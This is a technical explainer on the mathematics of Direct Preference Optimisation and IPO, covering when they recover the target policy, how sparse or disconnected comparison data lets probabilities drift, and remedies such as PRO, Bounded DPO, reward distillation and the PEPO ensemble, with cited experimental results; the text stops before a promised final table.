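L(π) = −E[ log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))) ]

The loss is averaged over comparisons, where y_w is the winning response and y_l is the losing one. The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of response y. Computing the loss requires only the probabilities of the two responses under π and π_ref, so DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training.

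For the target policy in the example, the implicit rewards are ln(0.6 × 3), ln(0.3 × 3) and ln(0.1 × 3), or about (0.59, −0.11, −1.20). Each is lower than the actual reward by β log Z = ln(10/3) ≈ 1.20, so the differences between them are correct.

### Working back from choices to the policy

The derivation shows that the target policy predicts people's preferences correctly. Recovering the target policy requires the converse, that any policy which minimises the loss is the target. Proving this takes three inferences, and the strict properness of log loss supports only one of them.

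Log loss recovers the preference probabilities. Let w(y, y′) be the share of comparisons that involve a given pair, p the probability that y wins, and q the probability that the policy implies. As with single actions, the excess log loss is a KL divergence, here one for each pair:

excess loss = Σ_pairs w(y, y′) [ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this decomposition for any distribution of comparisons, whether or not it fits Bradley–Terry. If some policy predicts all the probabilities correctly, every minimiser predicts them correctly for every pair with w above zero. Pairs that nobody compares don't affect the loss, just as unvisited states don't in behaviour cloning.

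The Bradley–Terry model turns these probabilities into reward differences. Inverting the sigmoid gives

r(y) − r(y′) = log(p/(1 − p))

which is ln 2, ln 6 and ln 3 for the three pairs. Any probability between 0 and 1 has log odds, so the inversion itself needs no assumption. The assumption is that the log odds of different pairs fit together, and that they equal differences in the same reward that the policy is supposed to maximise.

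Finally, normalisation turns the differences into a single policy. The minimiser's implicit rewards have the same differences as the true rewards, so

π(y)/π(y′) = (π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

In the example, response 1 must be twice as likely as response 2, and response 2 three times as likely as response 3. If response 3 has probability t, then response 2 has 3t and response 1 has 6t. The three probabilities add up to 1 only if t = 0.1, so the policy is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

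Rafailov and colleagues prove the general version for a reference policy that gives every response some probability. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce the same preferences, so comparisons cannot distinguish them, but they also have the same optimal policy. Among all the reward functions that differ from one another in this way, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π.

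### Why there is only one minimiser

Convexity gives a second proof, which also shows exactly how uniqueness can fail. The argument here follows Proposition 27 of Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used in DPO.)

Write the policy in terms of the network's scores s(y), usually called logits. The difference between two implicit rewards is then

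h(y, y′) = β [ s(y) − s(y′) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) ]

and a pair contributes −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h) to the expected loss. The second derivative of this expression with respect to h is σ(h)σ(−h), which is positive and does not depend on p. If the logits move in a direction v, then h changes at the rate β(v(y) − v(y′)). The second derivative of the whole loss along v is therefore

β² Σ_pairs w(y, y′) σ(h)σ(−h) (v(y) − v(y′))²

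No term in the sum is negative, so the loss is convex in the logits. If people compare every pair of responses, the sum is zero only when v(y) is the same for every response. Moving the logits along such a v adds the same constant to each of them, which leaves the policy unchanged.

At most one policy minimises the loss. If two different policies both did, their logits would differ by more than a constant, so the loss would be strictly convex along the line between those logits. It would then be lower at the midpoint than at either end, which is impossible if both ends are minima.

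Strict convexity does not establish Chen and colleagues' claim that a minimiser also exists for any set of preferences. For example, the function e^(−t) is strictly convex but has no minimum. If one response always beats another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their logits grows, so no policy that gives both responses some probability minimises it. When Bradley–Terry holds with finite rewards, the target policy attains the minimum, but a minimiser may still not exist for a finite sample of comparisons.

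The weights w(y, y′) affect how steeply the loss rises around the minimum, but not where the minimum is. Chen and colleagues prove that, as long as every response has some chance of being sampled, the minimiser is the same for all sampling distributions if and only if the preferences fit Bradley–Terry.

The steepness also depends on the factor β². For the same predicted win probabilities, the loss is a hundred times flatter in the logits at β = 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, than at β = 1.

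### Leaving out the third response

If people compare only responses 1 and 2, every policy that makes response 1 twice as likely as response 2 minimises the loss, as with the three actions in the first section. These policies have the form (2t, t, 1 − 3t), with t between 0 and 1/3. They include the target, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and also (0.02, 0.01, 0.97).

The table compares these two policies with the uniform reference policy. The column for all pairs assumes that people compare each pair equally often. The objective is expected reward minus the KL penalty.

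| Policy | Loss, all pairs | Loss, only 1 against 2 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.536 | 0.637 | 1.204 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.963 |
| (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) | 2.475 | 0.637 | −0.898 |

The last policy has a clearly higher loss than the target when people compare all three pairs. If they compare only responses 1 and 2, it has the same loss as the target, although it is far worse than not training at all by the developer's objective. The curvature formula explains the difference. If only the logit of response 3 is raised, the second derivative of the loss at the target is 0.10 with all three pairs and 0 with just the one.

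In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give a nearly identical example for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a squared-error alternative to DPO. Their reference policy is also uniform over three actions, the third action never appears in the data, and infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

The original objective counts every response that the policy might give, so its KL penalty rules out a policy this far from the reference. The DPO loss contains β and π_ref only in the differences between compared responses, so nothing in it keeps response 3 near its reference probability.

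*C2-DPO*, a 2025 paper on constrained versions of DPO, uses the same gap to explain why several groups have seen the probability of the preferred response fall during training. A comparison involves two unknown probabilities, but matching its target imposes only one condition on them. In the example, moving from the reference policy to (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) reduces the probability of the preferred response from 0.33 to 0.02 and still minimises the loss.

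Training a separate reward model doesn't close the gap by itself. The rewards (ln 2, 0, ln 97) fit the comparisons of responses 1 and 2 perfectly, and their optimal policy is (0.02, 0.01, 0.97). *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) nevertheless proves that the policies obtainable through a reward model are a proper subset of the minimisers of the DPO loss.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. If the reward model is unrestricted and the reference policy gives every response some probability, the policies that minimise the DPO loss are the same as those that are optimal under RLHF. Any minimiser π of the DPO loss is then the optimal policy for the reward β log(π/π_ref), which fits the comparisons equally well. But if the reference policy gives some response probability zero, the KL penalty rules out that response in RLHF, while the DPO loss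 does not depend on its probability unless it appears in a comparison.

### Comparisons must connect all the responses

The DPO loss can have a unique minimiser even if people never compare some pairs of responses. In the comparison graph, each response is a point, and a line joins any two responses that people sometimes compare. Under Bradley–Terry, the loss has a unique minimiser exactly when this graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines joins every response to every other.

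This follows from the curvature formula. The loss is flat along a direction v only if v has equal values at the two ends of every line. If the graph is connected, v is therefore the same everywhere, so moving along it adds the same constant to every logit and does not change the policy. If the graph splits into separate groups, adding a constant to the logits of one group does not change any compared difference, but it moves probability into or out of that group.

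The minimiser has the right relative probabilities within each group, and only the division of probability between groups is undetermined. Fang and colleagues give the corresponding condition for the scores themselves, which are identified up to one additive constant if the graph is connected. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) notes that each group needs its own normalising condition when the graph is disconnected. A policy has only one such condition, that its probabilities add up to 1, so k − 1 numbers remain free when there are k groups.

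For n responses, n − 1 well-chosen pairs are enough for the recovery. In the example, comparing response 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 gives odds of 2 and 3, so response 1 would beat response 3 with odds of 2 × 3 = 6, even if nobody compared them. This inference depends entirely on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Comparing responses 1 and 3 directly would add nothing to the recovery but would test that assumption.

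A connected graph can still leave the policy poorly determined in practice. If 99% of comparisons are between responses 1 and 2 and 1% are between 2 and 3, the target is the only minimiser, but the policy (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) has an excess loss of only 0.029. Its excess loss is 1.94 when the three pairs are equally common.

### Connectivity in language-model data

For a language model, the graph has a point for every possible text. If people compare pairs sampled from a reference model that gives every text nonzero probability, the graph is complete in the limit of unlimited data, but the graph from any real dataset is far from complete. In one of their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues generated four continuations for each prompt and used all six pairs, which connects those four texts to one another but not to any other text.

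One remedy is to change the loss. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the problem to a regularising term that DPO oversimplifies. Restoring the full term holds the probability ratios of unobserved responses at a baseline, if an optimal policy exists and the sampling distribution gives every response some probability. Computing the term exactly would require going through all those responses, so the method uses an approximation.

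Otherwise, the network's shared parameters have to fill the gaps by applying what it learns about some texts to others. Pukdee and colleagues define a "connectivity degree" that takes this into account. For any two reward functions the model can represent, they divide the mean squared disagreement about reward differences on the compared pairs by the variance of the disagreement on the responses of interest. The connectivity degree is the lowest such ratio. A value near zero means two reward functions can agree on the data and still differ widely on the responses of interest.

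When each response has its own score, the connectivity degree is equivalent to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, a standard measure of how well connected a graph is. That eigenvalue is positive when the graph is connected and zero when it is not. When the reward is linear in a set of features, the connectivity degree becomes the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so a few comparisons can determine the rewards of many responses if those comparisons vary all the features. Pukdee and colleagues' bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the connectivity degree.

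They also measured it on real data. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, using text representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average reward margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
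| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP led to better predictions than the two datasets that emphasise safety, despite its smaller margins, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its higher connectivity. But the dataset with the lowest connectivity did not have the lowest accuracy, and comparing four datasets that differ in many ways can't isolate the effect of connectivity. The researchers also ran synthetic experiments in which they varied the comparisons and kept the rewards fixed. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy in these experiments, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

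### Tests with known rewards

Testing recovery directly requires preferences from a known reward. Pukdee and colleagues used a small neural network as the true reward for 16 items and generated preferences from the Bradley–Terry model. They then trained a second network of the same architecture on these preferences. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028. The typical error in the rewards, which ranged from −1 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.10. This agrees with the theory, although the errors shrank slowly given a thousandfold increase in data. The experiment tested only the reward model, not a policy derived from it.

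Rafailov and colleagues' best-controlled experiment used a sentiment classifier as the true reward for continuing film reviews. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so the difference probably comes from how well each optimises. The experiment does not test recovery under Bradley–Terry, because the continuation with the higher classifier score always won, and finite Bradley–Terry rewards cannot produce such certain preferences.

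In summarising forum posts, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. These results measure the quality of the summaries, and a policy can do well on them without matching the target's probabilities.

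## DPO and IPO on a finite set of comparisons

DPO recovers the target policy when the preference probabilities are known exactly, which would require unlimited comparisons. Real datasets often contain only one judgement of each pair of responses, so a response's recorded win frequency is 0 or 1, whatever the true probability. Minimising the DPO loss fits that recorded frequency.

### One comparison per pair

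Suppose that someone compares two responses once and prefers y_w to y_l. Let

h = log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))

For a comparison between two responses, h is how far the policy has moved their log-ratio from its reference value. The comparison adds log(1 + e^(−βh)) to the DPO loss. This term falls towards zero as h grows, so no finite h minimises it.

The parameter β is supposed to keep the policy near the reference, but here it only sets how large h must be to reach a given loss. To reach a loss of 0.1 with β = 1, the policy has to multiply the odds of the winner against the loser by 9.5. With β = 0.1, it has to multiply them by about 6 billion. In both cases the loss would fall further if training continued.

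Azar and colleagues consider a pair of responses where people prefer the first with probability 0.8. With β = 1 and a reference policy that considers the two equally likely, the target policy is (0.8, 0.2). If the data contain only one comparison, the first response wins 80% of the time, and the loss is then lowest when the policy gives the second response probability zero. The other 20% of the time, the loss is lowest when the policy never gives the response that most people prefer. Even five comparisons would be unanimous 33% of the time. Strict properness does not prevent this, because a strictly proper loss recovers whichever frequencies the data contain.

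A separate reward model has the same problem in theory, since only an infinite reward gap gives a preference probability of 1. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it never fits the recorded preferences exactly. The underfitted rewards keep the policy near the reference. DPO lacks this benefit because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

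With several comparisons for one prompt, the log-ratios diverge whenever the responses split into two groups and one group won every comparison between them. Raising all the winning group's logits together always lowers the loss further. If the comparisons connect all the responses and there is no such split, the loss has a single minimiser with finite log-ratios. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the minimiser is the reference policy.

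### Where the probability can go

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. Proposition 1 of the paper states that, for any β above zero, h goes to infinity for every pair at every global minimiser. This happens because training can change each pair's log-ratio independently when the pairs share no responses, and each pair's loss is lowest in the limit of an infinite log-ratio.

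A corollary identifies the minimisers when the reference policy gives every response positive probability. A policy then minimises the loss exactly when it gives zero probability to every losing response and positive probability, however small, to every winning one. The remaining probability can go to responses that appear in no comparison.

If the three responses have target policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a uniform reference, and the data consist of one win for response 1 over response 2, then with β = 1 the target policy has a DPO loss of 0.405. The policies (0.01, 0, 0.99) and (1, 0, 0) both have a loss of zero.

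Here h diverges because each pair has too few judgements, and more judgements of the same pairs would fix this. Probability could still move to response 3, because that freedom comes from a separate problem, the connectivity problem from the previous section.

Fisch and colleagues consider their assumptions fairly realistic, because most datasets have one or a few judgements per pair and networks have billions of parameters. But a network's parameters are shared between responses, and this affects which of the many minimisers training approaches. They illustrate this with a policy that draws each word independently. Suppose the only words are "good", "bad" and "film", all equally likely at first, and "good film" beats "bad film". Gradient descent on the DPO loss raises the score of "good" by t, lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount and leaves the score of "film" unchanged, because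 both responses contain it. The probability of "good film" rises from 0.11 to 0.16 at t = 1, then falls to 0.04 at t = 3 as "good" takes probability from "film". By then, "good good" has a probability of 0.90.

Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses. The word example suggests it should be worse when the two responses are similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that Razin and colleagues found this in language models, and that removing pairs with similar internal representations can work better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses. In one of their cases, DPO training moved probability away from refusals, and the model began to comply with a dangerous request it had previously refused.

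*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks the effect by recording the average log-probability of the responses as GPT-2 Medium trains on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs.

| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap kept growing, as the theory predicts, while a typical preferred response became more than 10²⁶ times less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in *Rethinking DPO* when they trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. The total probability of the two responses in each pair also fell, so other texts must have become more likely. Both experiments repeat a small dataset far more often than developers normally would, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of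 its usual size.

A fall in a response's probability is sometimes correct. In the three-response example, response 2 usually beats response 3, yet the target policy lowers response 2 from 0.33 to 0.30 because response 1 is even better. But when the data don't determine the overall level, the DPO loss is the same whether or not the fall is the right size.

### IPO

Azar and colleagues blame the divergence on the quantity that DPO maximises. They define a family of objectives,

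E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(π, π_ref)

where y comes from the policy π, y′ comes from the distribution μ that supplies responses for comparison, and Ψ is an increasing function. The parameter τ has the same role as β. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting Ψ(p) to the log odds log(p/(1 − p)) gives the objective behind DPO. Log odds have no upper limit, so a preference probability of 1 outweighs any KL penalty. They also count a rise from 0.99 to 0.9933 as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60.

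IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p. The policy then maximises the probability of beating a response drawn from μ, minus the penalty. Write W(y) for the average probability that y beats a draw from μ. The optimal policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(W(y)/τ)

Since W lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), however one-sided people's preferences are.

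To find this policy without reinforcement learning, Azar and colleagues minimise a squared loss. Let h(y, y′) be the log-ratio from before, now for any two responses. The loss is

L(π) = E[(h(y, y′) − (W(y) − W(y′))/τ)²]

with y and y′ drawn independently from μ. The optimal policy makes every square zero, so a minimiser exists whatever people's preferences are, and Bradley–Terry need not hold. Their theorem says that the minimiser is also unique if μ and π_ref give positive probability to exactly the same responses, and the search covers only policies that do so too. The proof resembles the convexity argument for DPO: the loss is quadratic in the logits and flat only when all of them shift by the same amount. If μ leaves out a response that π_ref includes, uniqueness fails, as in their example with an action that never appears in the data.

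### Why single judgements are enough for IPO

Nobody observes the average win rates in the loss above, so in practice IPO replaces W(y) − W(y′) with I, which is 1 if y won the recorded comparison and 0 if it lost. This looks wrong at first because, for responses 1 and 2 in the running example, I averages 2/3, while the difference in win rates under uniform sampling is 0.15.

The errors cancel over the whole distribution. Let u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′). When both squares are expanded, the only terms that involve the policy and differ between the two losses are the average of hI and the average of h(W(y) − W(y′)). For the first, I averages W(y) for a given y and 1 − W(y′) for a given y′, so

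E[hI] = E[u(y)W(y)] − E[u(y′)(1 − W(y′))] = E[u(y)(2W(y) − 1)]

The second average simplifies to the same expression, because y and y′ are independent and W has mean one half. The two losses therefore differ by a constant, so they have the same minimiser.

The cancellation requires both responses to be independent draws from the same distribution. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* follows a common way of preparing UltraFeedback, which pairs the highest-rated of four responses with a random one of the other three. These pairs don't meet that requirement, so the policy that minimises IPO's loss on them is generally not the one that maximises IPO's stated objective.

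Each comparison enters the loss twice, once in each order, and the two terms combine into

(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²

plus a constant. Training therefore pulls every winner's log-ratio towards the same finite number. We can also read this as a Brier loss. If the policy predicts that y_w wins with probability q = ½ + τh, the expression equals (1 − q)²/τ². This prediction reaches 1 when h = 1/(2τ), whereas the sigmoid that DPO uses never reaches 1 at all.

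The next table shows the probability that the minimiser gives to the response most people prefer, again for the pair with a true preference of 0.8, a uniform reference policy and β = τ = 1.

| Loss | Unlimited comparisons | One comparison, which it wins | One comparison, which it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| IPO | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

IPO's policy depends much less than DPO's on how a single judgement turns out. However, IPO doesn't determine the total probability of the compared responses. If there is a third response that nobody compared, a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.0062, 0.0038 and 0.99 has almost the same loss as the best policy.

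### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on problems with three actions and no prompt. They fitted one score per action with 18,000 steps of Adam and repeated each run with ten random seeds. In the first dataset, a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c, once each. DPO converged to always choosing a for every τ they tried. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as τ increased, and with τ = 1 its loss is lowest when the policy chooses a, b and c with probabilities 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

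Fisch and colleagues point out that, on this kind of data, extra evidence that a is better than c reduces the probability IPO gives to a. If we remove the comparison between a and c, the IPO minimiser moves to (0.51, 0.31, 0.19). This happens because IPO uses the same target gap, 1/(2τ), for every pair. The comparisons of a with b and b with c together imply a gap of twice that size between a and c, and the squared loss penalises the excess once the data include that pair. Independent sampling also would not keep producing the smaller dataset for long, since it would eventually draw a comparison between a and c.

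DPO can also give zero probability to an action merely because it never wins a comparison. Azar and colleagues expect this to be common in practice, because most responses in a large space appear only once or twice. The dataset printed for this experiment cannot produce the effect because it never compares the third action, but adding one comparison that the third action loses is enough. If a and b each beat the other once and a beats c once, DPO's minimiser is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for every τ, while IPO with τ = 1 gives (0.38, 0.38, 0.23).

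Their last experiment has four actions with partly cyclic preferences. Action 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time, and action 1 beats action 2 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. With τ = 0.1, they report that IPO picks action 4 and DPO picks action 1, and they attribute DPO's choice to the extreme 99%. The published probabilities don't support this explanation. When every pair is equally common, the DPO minimiser ranks actions by average win rate, which is 0.69 for action 4 and 0.50 for action 1, so with unlimited data DPO would also pick action 4. The reported difference must come from some other feature of the experiment.

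### Unique minimisers of two losses

IPO's loss has a unique minimiser, by its uniqueness theorem, but it can differ from DPO's. In the running example, with preference probabilities of 2/3, 6/7 and 3/4, the average win rates under uniform sampling are 0.675, 0.528 and 0.298. With a uniform reference, IPO's population minimiser at τ = 1 is therefore about (0.39, 0.34, 0.27), while DPO's at β = 1 is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

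Both methods fit people's preferences accurately. IPO's policy predicts win probabilities of 0.65, 0.88 and 0.73 for the three pairs, all within 0.02 of the truth. The policies differ because DPO and IPO convert win probabilities into policies in different ways.

Much of the difference in this example comes from scale. Differences in win rates are smaller than differences in log odds, so the same number for τ and β means a stronger penalty in IPO. With τ = 0.21, IPO gives (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), which matches DPO to two decimal places. Changing τ does not make the two policies match in general. If the playing strengths were 1,000, 10 and 1, DPO with β = 1 would make response 1 a hundred times as likely as response 2, and response 2 ten times as likely as response 3. If τ were set so that IPO also made response 2 ten times as likely as response 3, IPO would make response 1 only about 20 times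 as likely as response 2.

Which target is better depends on what the preference probabilities mean. If people's choices follow Bradley–Terry and the scores measure how good the responses are, DPO's target policy trades quality against distance from the reference in the intended way, and IPO would shrink large differences in quality. But a preference probability may instead be the share of people who favour a response. DPO's objective then treats moving from 99% to 99.9% agreement as equal to moving from 50% to 91%, and it isn't obvious that the first is worth as much as the second.

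Data are also least informative at the extremes. A response that beats some alternative 99% of the time has a 37% chance of winning all of the first 100 comparisons, and one that beats the same alternative 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. If the two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, DPO's target with β = 0.1 makes the second about 10¹⁰ times as likely as the first. Few datasets could support that distinction, and IPO's bounded target is the more cautious choice when data are sparse.

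IPO's own drawback is that its target depends on which responses people compared. With τ = 0.1 in the running example, response 2 gets a probability of 0.23 if 80% of the draws from μ are response 3, but 0.16 if 80% are response 1. DPO's target is the same in both cases if Bradley–Terry holds.

### Restoring the full penalty

The unfixed level of the probabilities is a problem for both losses. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* explains it by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. Let p be the probability that y beats y′, and r the difference between their implicit rewards. The pair's expected loss is

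−p log σ(r) − (1 − p) log σ(−r) = −(p − ½) r + KL(½, σ(r)) + constant

where the KL term compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads with probability σ(r). Averaging over independent draws from μ turns this into

−β E[s(y) log π(y)] + ½ E[KL(½, σ(r))]

again up to a constant, where s(y) is the average win rate of y minus one half. The first part pushes up the probability of responses that win more than half the time and pushes down the others. The second part needs no preference labels. If μ gives every response some probability, the second part is zero only when the policy equals the reference policy, so it acts as a penalty on distance.

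Standard DPO computes both parts of its loss from the compared pairs alone. On those pairs the penalty depends only on ratios within each pair, so it no longer ties the two responses' total probability to the reference. Since the penalty needs no labels, one can also compute it on other responses. The method, called PRO, does this with little computation by treating all the unseen responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the responses in the data. The paper proves that, where minimisers exist, this shortcut gives the labelled responses exactly the same probabilities as the full penalty would. It also fixes the total for the unseen responses at a constant multiple of their reference total.

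A minimiser exists if the penalty has a weight of at least 1/η², where η is the share of the probability in μ that the researcher gives to the labelled responses. At exactly that weight, PRO is equivalent to DPO with invented ties, in which every pair that includes an unseen response counts as an even match. If response 1 beats response 2 once and response 3 is unseen, then with a uniform reference, β = 1 and η = ½, the minimiser is about (0.52, 0.18, 0.30). It is unique and sensible, but it depends partly on the invented ties, so it need not be the target.

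The researchers trained Pythia-6.9B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. As DPO training went on, responses became much longer and their win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell, while length and win rate stayed steady under PRO. The researchers treat growing length as a sign of undetermined probabilities. However, average response length also rose from 113.6 to 235.6 under Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which does not compare pairs and should not have this problem, so the growth may have other causes.

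They also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over several values of β. PRO for pairs scored 29.0 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, against 19.2 for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses to open-ended requests, its length-adjusted score was 20.2, against 18.4 for DPO. DPO was slightly ahead on a science test, at 61.8 against 61.3.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a related diagnosis, that the implicit reward is not normalised, and adds a term that conserves the total probability of each pair.

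### Limiting the effect of rejected responses

Cho and colleagues focus on the losing response. Driving its probability to zero is enough to minimise the DPO loss for a pair, whatever happens to the winner. Their method, Bounded DPO, replaces π(y_l) in the loss with the mixture

λπ(y_l) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l)

for some λ between 0 and 1. The mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l), so once the loser has almost no probability, the loss falls further only if the winner gains.

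For a dataset with one pair, they prove that the minimiser gives the winner probability 1, and that if the loss never rises during training from the reference policy, the winner's probability never drops below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_w). The second result holds because the ratio of the winner's probability to the mixture can't fall below its starting value, π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l), and the mixture is always at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l).

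Bounded DPO thus has a unique minimiser after a single comparison, but that policy always gives the same response, which is as far from (0.8, 0.2) as DPO could get after the same comparison. Even with unlimited comparisons of that pair, λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a uniform reference, the Bounded DPO loss is lowest when the preferred response has probability 0.76, not 0.80. With the mixture, the predicted win probabilities of the two responses no longer add up to 1, and the loss is no longer proper for the outcome of the comparison.

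Two older remedies served as baselines. One adds log loss on the preferred response, which amounts to behaviour cloning on the winners. With common settings (β = 0.1 and a weight of 1), this term pushes up the winner's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and in the small Qwen experiment it drove the winners' probabilities towards 1. The other, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the winner's probability falls below its reference value.

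| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | School mathematics, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO plus log loss | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO came first each time, but it beat the next-best method by less than a point. Each figure comes from one training run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so these margins could be noise.

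### Learning from finite rewards

Fisch and colleagues return to a separate reward model but keep the simple training of DPO. They first fit a reward r to the comparisons and then train the policy to match its differences:

E[(r(y) − r(y′) − βh(y, y′))²]

They call this reward distillation. If the rewards are finite, so are the log-ratios at the minimum. By their Theorem 1, if the pairs cover all possible responses and the reference policy gives each response nonzero probability, the minimiser is exactly the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. The theorem holds for any finite reward and does not assume Bradley–Terry.

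If r is the true reward, this recovers the target policy. Otherwise it recovers the best policy for a mistaken reward, so the statistical problem remains in the reward model. Without regularisation, a reward model trained for long enough on single judgements also has diverging rewards. The experiments also reused the compared pairs for distillation, and those pairs do not cover all responses.

To allow for errors in the reward, Fisch and colleagues propose a cautious version with several reward models. The policy maximises its improvement over the reference policy, as rated by whichever model rates that improvement lowest, minus the KL penalty. They prove in Theorem 2 that the solution is whichever of the models' optimal policies is closest to the reference policy. This requires the set of rewards to include all averages of its members, which a finite list does not. For example, if the reference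 policy is uniform and one model prefers response 1 by the same margin as another prefers response 2, the cautious solution is the reference policy, which is optimal for neither model.

They tested distillation on summaries of forum posts, using a trained reward model in place of human judges. They built training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the full data. When longer summaries won half the time or less, every version with distillation got significantly higher reward than DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. The gain was small on ordinary data about helpfulness, where the five-model version beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

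The large gains therefore came from data with a systematic length bias, which is a different problem from judging each pair only once. The gains are good evidence that separate reward models make training more robust, but only indirect evidence about diverging log-ratios.

### Requiring several policies to agree

The ensemble method PEPO comes from Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. It splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one policy on each with a slightly more conservative DPO loss. It then combines them:

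π_out(y) ∝ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y) e^(−ζ_ℓ)

Here π_ℓ is the policy from subset ℓ, and ζ_ℓ puts the policies on a common scale using the comparisons outside that subset. A response gets a high probability only if it is likely under every policy, so a chance win in one subset has little influence. The analysis also bounds each policy's log-ratios, which directly rules out divergence.

The guarantee concerns how much of the objective the combined policy loses. For one prompt, let π_data be the distribution of the responses that people compared, and define

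C* = Σ_y π*(y)²/π_data(y)

Barla and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of prompts and responses, the shortfall from π* is at most of order √(C*/N) for N comparisons, times a factor that depends on the number of prompts and responses and on the range of the rewards. Guarantees for DPO instead involve the largest value of this sum over all policies. If π_data is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) and the target is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), then C* is 1.9, whereas a policy that always gives response 3 has a value of 100. The rarity of response 3 in the data therefore loosens a bound based on C* much less than one based on the largest value.

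A small shortfall also means that the policy is close to the target. The objective equals a constant minus β KL(π, π*), so a shortfall of ε means a KL divergence of ε/β. In this restricted setting, PEPO therefore recovers the target as data accumulate, and it does not require π_data to be known.

However, this setting is very different from language modelling. The number of comparisons the theorem requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which makes the guarantee useless for whole texts. With one prompt, three responses and 95% confidence, the theorem requires 19 policies, but the language-model experiments worked best with two or three. Those experiments also combined the policies one token at a time, which is faster than the exact method but is not covered by the proof.

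PEPO still helped in practice. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not solve the problem, because some checkpoints with higher validation losses had better win rates. Barla and colleagues also compared PEPO with two other cautious methods: χ²PO, which penalises distance from the reference policy more heavily, and DPO with an added supervised loss. The table gives each method's win rate in percent at its best epoch.

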